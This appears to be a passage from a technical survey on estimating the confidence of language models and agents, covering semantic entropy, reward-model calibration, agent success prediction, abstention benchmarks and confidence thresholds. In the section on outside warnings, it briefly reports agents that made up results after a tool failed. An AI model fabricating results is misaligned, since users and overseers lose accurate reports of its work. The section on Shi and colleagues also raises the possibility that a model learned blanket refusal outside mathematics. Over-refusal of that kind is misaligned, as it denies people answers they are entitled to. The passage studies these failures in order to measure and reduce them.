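The main subject of that paper is a method that needs no labelled examples. Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that a different random seed would give a different answer. The system samples several answers to the same question and sorts them into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model, GPT-3.5, decides. If the groups $C_i$ have probabilities $P(C_i\mid x)$, the semantic entropy is

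$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_i P(C_i\mid x)\,\log P(C_i\mid x).$$

For models that don't reveal probabilities, the share of answers in each group can stand in for $P(C_i\mid x)$.

Suppose the model gives ten answers about where the organist died. Six say Vienna in various wordings, three say Graz and one says Linz. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\log 0.6+0.3\log 0.3+0.1\log 0.1)=0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90.$$

If all ten answers meant Vienna, the entropy would be zero. A method that counted ten different wordings as ten different answers would give 2.30 in both cases.

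Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five question sets and six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC for predicting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for both the probe and entropy without grouping. The researchers withheld the passages that normally accompany some of these questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them.

The system splits longer texts into claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and samples new answers to those questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method worked better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true.

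Semantic entropy does not detect a falsehood that the model repeats consistently. If all ten samples affirm a popular misconception, the entropy is zero, just as it is for a well-known fact. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition of confabulation. Fine-tuning could make them more common, for instance by teaching the model to give the same wrong answer by default. In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, RLHF also made summaries of the same post more alike, so agreement between samples may partly reflect training rather than knowledge.

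The grouping step can cause false alarms too. When some answers gave the exact launch date of a television service and others gave only the year, the method put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

### A reward model on translated and scrambled text

Developers also use reward models to judge answers, so a reward model's confidence needs to stay reliable when inputs differ from its training data. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this. The test gave a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open project, pairs of summaries that people had compared. The model's confidence in a choice is $\sigma(|r_0-r_1|)$, where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the two summaries' scores, so a difference of 2 gives 88%.

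To measure calibration, they sorted the comparisons into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{confidence}(B_m)-\text{accuracy}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of comparisons in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. If the model is 90% confident and 70% accurate in half of its comparisons, and 60% confident and 60% accurate in the rest, the ECE is 10%.

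The reward model was trained on English text. For the shifted tests, the researchers translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The last column shows how well an energy-based detector, described below, recognised the translated text.

| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC of detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3 | 14.5 | – |
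| Translated | English | 70.3 | 10.8 | 0.63 |
| English | Translated | 65.7 | 20.0 | 0.73 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4 | 19.8 | 0.77 |

A response shift did more harm than a prompt shift. Machine translation may have caused some of that harm by turning the better summary into the worse one.

The researchers then randomly inserted, deleted and replaced words to vary the size of the shift. With a few changes to the summaries, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on normal English. But a reward model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, as when it is 50% confident and right half the time. LeVine and colleagues also point out that the human preferences may no longer apply to badly scrambled summaries.

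Scrambling the prompts had much less effect. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than the researchers expected, so the reward model can probably rank many pairs of summaries without using the original post.

Their detector applies the energy score to the two rewards:

$$S=-\log\big(e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}\big).$$

They chose it because it needs only the reward model's outputs, not its training data or internal numbers. As the table shows, it recognised translated summaries better than translated prompts, but it was still weak. At the usual threshold, which lets 95% of familiar pairs through, it also let through about 60% of the fully translated pairs.

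A likely reason is that the loss for reward models doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so it doesn't tie that level to familiarity. Rewards of 5 and 3 represent the same preference as rewards of 0 and −2, but the first pair has an energy of −5.1 and the second has an energy of −0.1. Two poor summaries of an ordinary post could look unfamiliar just because their rewards are low.

### Confidence from the model in doubt

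Most of these signals come from the network whose reliability is in question. If training has linked an obscure name to the wrong city, the same parameters produce both the wrong city and its high probability. Asking the model to check its answer has the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues tested a baseline that showed the model several of its own answers and asked whether the main one was true. It reached an AUROC of 0.70, even with solved examples in the prompt.

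Such signals can still work, because a network that gets a fact wrong may still compute something that reflects how weakly it learned that fact. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis about blind guesses depends on networks doing this. But people have to measure how the signal relates to errors in real answers, and the measurement describes only the queries they used.

### Confidence over a whole search

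An agent takes many steps, and there is more than one thing its confidence could refer to. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines confidence at step $t$ as the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything so far:

$$c_t\approx P(Y=1\mid h_t).$$

$Y$ is 1 if the agent completes the task, and $h_t$ is the history up to that step. The definition doesn't depend on whether the current step is correct, since several actions may be good. According to the paper, a score pooled over all steps and tasks also reflects depth and difficulty, not just foresight. If long attempts usually fail, a program that lowers its confidence a little at every step will beat chance without reading anything.

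*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that reliable confidence in each step is not enough to give reliable confidence in the whole attempt. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, and at each one it is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. With these same step scores, 60% of attempts contain no error if errors are independent, 95% if the errors all fall in the same attempts, and 50% if no two errors fall in the same attempt.

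The simplest approach is to ask the agent to rate its confidence as a number when it gives its answer. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this approach with two open models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, on the hard browsing questions of BrowseComp. The prompt told the models to assume that every question had an answer and never to reply that they couldn't find it, so a low confidence score was the only permitted way to indicate a failed search.

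Both models were badly overconfident. When the better model reported 90% to 94% confidence, it was right 53% of the time. Reported confidence still helped predict accuracy, which was close to zero when confidence was below 70% and more than twice the overall average when it was above 95%.

Ou and colleagues had the agent restart its search whenever its confidence in an answer was below a threshold, up to ten attempts in all. If no attempt reached the threshold, the system returned the answer with the highest confidence.

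| BrowseComp | gpt-oss-120b, correct (%) | Average attempts | DeepSeek-V3.1, correct (%) | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8 | 1 | 29.5 | 1 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 10 | 36.7 | 10 |
| Restart until confident | 52.1 | 3.8 | 41.3 | 5.7 |
| Same, with rejected answers forbidden | 54.5 | 3.9 | 41.8 | 5.7 |
| Any of ten attempts correct | 70.3 | 10 | 68.6 | 10 |

Restarting beat a majority vote while using about half as many attempts or fewer. Forbidding rejected answers did not always help. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, it lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 59.2% to 54.3%, perhaps because more of the rejected answers were right.

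The threshold was the lowest confidence, measured on a separate set of questions, above which accuracy exceeded the overall average by a chosen percentage. If overall accuracy is 30% and the required relative improvement is 20%, only 36% of the answers above the threshold have to be correct. This threshold is good enough for deciding whether to search again, but a user would need a much stricter one to rely on the answer.

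### Learning from the record of the attempt

Token probabilities from an agent's whole attempt can give a better-calibrated estimate of success than the agent's stated confidence. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) turned these probabilities into 48 features, which describe how confidence changed between steps, how much it varied within a step, its level at the start and end, and how long the attempt took. A logistic regression used the features to estimate the chance of success. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10, compared with 0.45 for the agent's stated confidence.

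They also trained this calibrator on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to another. The table compares it with a calibrator trained on the same kind of questions as those in the test.

| Trained on → used on | ECE, own training | ECE, transferred | AUROC, own training | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA → HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
| SimpleQA → GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
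| MMLU-Pro → StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro → HLE | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of very difficult questions. The transferred calibrator ranked the attempts on HLE as well as the specially trained one did, but its probabilities were off by 50 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this error to different forms of reasoning, since MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice.

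A lower success rate on unfamiliar tasks may also make confidence scores too high. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work showing that what a confidence score means depends on the overall success rate. Suppose a calibrator tuned where 70% of attempts succeed reports an 80% chance of success for some pattern of features. The odds of success are then 4, compared with average odds of 2.33, so the pattern multiplies the odds by 1.71. On new tasks where only 20% of attempts succeed, the average odds are 0.25, and the same pattern gives odds of 0.43, or a 30% chance of success, but the calibrator still reports 80%. The ordering of the attempts doesn't change.

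Training on more varied questions improved calibration. When Zhang and colleagues trained on seven question sets and tested on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.118, compared with 0.142 after training on GAIA itself. However, the confidence scores were slightly worse at ranking successes above failures, with an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.69.

Probes can also use the record. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) trained a probe on the average of coding agents' internal states at the end of each action, excluding the final submission. The table shows the AUROC for the largest of the paper's three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

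| Signal | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output probability | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Zhang and colleagues' features | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Probe on internal states | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The study trained and tested the probe on the same kind of task each time, so these figures don't show how well it would work in a new environment. The study also shows that output probability can be well calibrated but barely distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python, it had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of 0.52. Predicting the average success rate for every task would give about the same result.

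### Warnings from outside the model

Some signs of a likely error appear only when an agent acts. A shopping site may return the same error message three times, a search may return no results, or one page may say that Kepler died in Regensburg while another says Linz. These signs don't depend on the model's assessment of its own reliability, so using them partly avoids relying on the model whose output is in doubt. For example, a program can count repeated failed actions without querying the model.

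These signals can mislead. Repeated errors may come from a broken website rather than mistakes by the agent. Five pages may agree because they all copied one source. If the agent stops after the first page, it may miss conflicting information elsewhere.

A warning is also useless if the agent ignores it, as the OpenAgent agents did when they made up results after a tool failed. It is safer to have the surrounding software act on such warnings, for example by stopping the agent after the third identical error.

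### Declining to answer

GopherCite, a 2022 system described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), used a reward model to decide when to abstain. GopherCite supported each answer with a quotation. A program checked that the quotation was word for word, and a reward model trained on human ratings scored the answer and its evidence. In the simplest form of such a rule, the system answers only if its best candidate scores above a threshold $\tau$:

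$$\max_i r(x,y_i)\ge\tau.$$

The raters judged whether the quotation supported the answer, so a faithful quotation from an unreliable page could still pass. A single threshold is also reliable only if scores are comparable across questions, which isn't guaranteed.

Many systems let the language model decide whether to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 data sets containing over 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. Some had false premises or depended on personal opinion, and others left out necessary information. One asks for a dog's drug dose at 5 mg per kilogram without giving the dog's weight. A model counted as abstaining if it asked for the weight or pointed out that it was missing.

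The main measure was recall, the share of such questions on which the model abstained. Larger Llama models did little better than small ones. Two models fine-tuned further for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions they started from, and the drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the subjects of that training. Letting models reason longer before answering generally raised accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer.

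Kirichenko and colleagues also compared successive versions of Tülu 3. SFT and preference tuning with DPO improved abstention in most categories, though SFT sharply reduced it when the question lacked context. The last stage, RL with automatic checks, reduced abstention. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped considerably, so part of the failure comes from the models' default behavior. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. The models in AbstentionBench are old by the standards of late 2026, and GPT-5-mini abstained much more readily than its predecessor.

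Shi and colleagues' study of RL in mathematics shows that a refusal rate alone can be misleading. Their remedy, making 10% of the training problems unanswerable, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate from 8% to 85% on a set of unanswerable word problems. It also raised the rate from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions, although all the training problems were mathematical.

Shi and colleagues interpret this as the model's general ability to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But every answerable question in their tests came from mathematics or a similar subject, so a model that had learned to refuse everything except solvable mathematics problems would get nearly the same scores. Adding factual questions that the model could answer would distinguish between these two explanations.

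### Thresholds that fail on new queries

Developers can evaluate a system that abstains below a confidence threshold by its coverage, the share of queries it answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both, and plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve.

In this invented example, developers want a risk of at most 10%. They test an agent on 1,000 familiar queries and choose a threshold of 70%. The agent then receives 1,000 queries from a new source.

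| Minimum confidence | Familiar: coverage (%) | Familiar: risk (%) | New: coverage (%) | New: risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20.5 | 100 | 54.0 |
| 50% | 90 | 15.0 | 80 | 46.3 |
| 70% | 75 | 10.0 | 60 | 40.0 |
| 90% | 50 | 5.0 | 30 | 30.0 |

At the chosen threshold, the risk on the new queries is four times what the developers intended. Risk falls as the threshold rises, so confidence still separates better answers from worse ones, but no threshold in the table lowers the risk to 10%. The agent also abstains more often on the new queries, which could give the false impression that the safeguard is working.

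Measuring risk over both kinds of query together hides the failure on new ones. If one query in five comes from the new source, the overall risk is 15%, even though 40% of the answers to new queries are wrong.

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) tested a question-answering model that abstained when its highest output probability fell below a threshold. The threshold gave 80% accuracy on a mixture of familiar and new questions. The model was 92% accurate on the familiar questions it answered, which made up 62% of its answers, so its accuracy on the new ones must have been about 60%. With a separate calibrator, the model answered fewer new questions and more familiar ones at the same overall accuracy.

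The direct remedy is to check some answers from the new source. If the true risk is 40%, a random sample of 100 answered queries will estimate it with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to rule out a risk of 10%. A novelty detector can help choose which queries to check first, but it would miss the question about the organist, so part of the sample should come from queries that look familiar.
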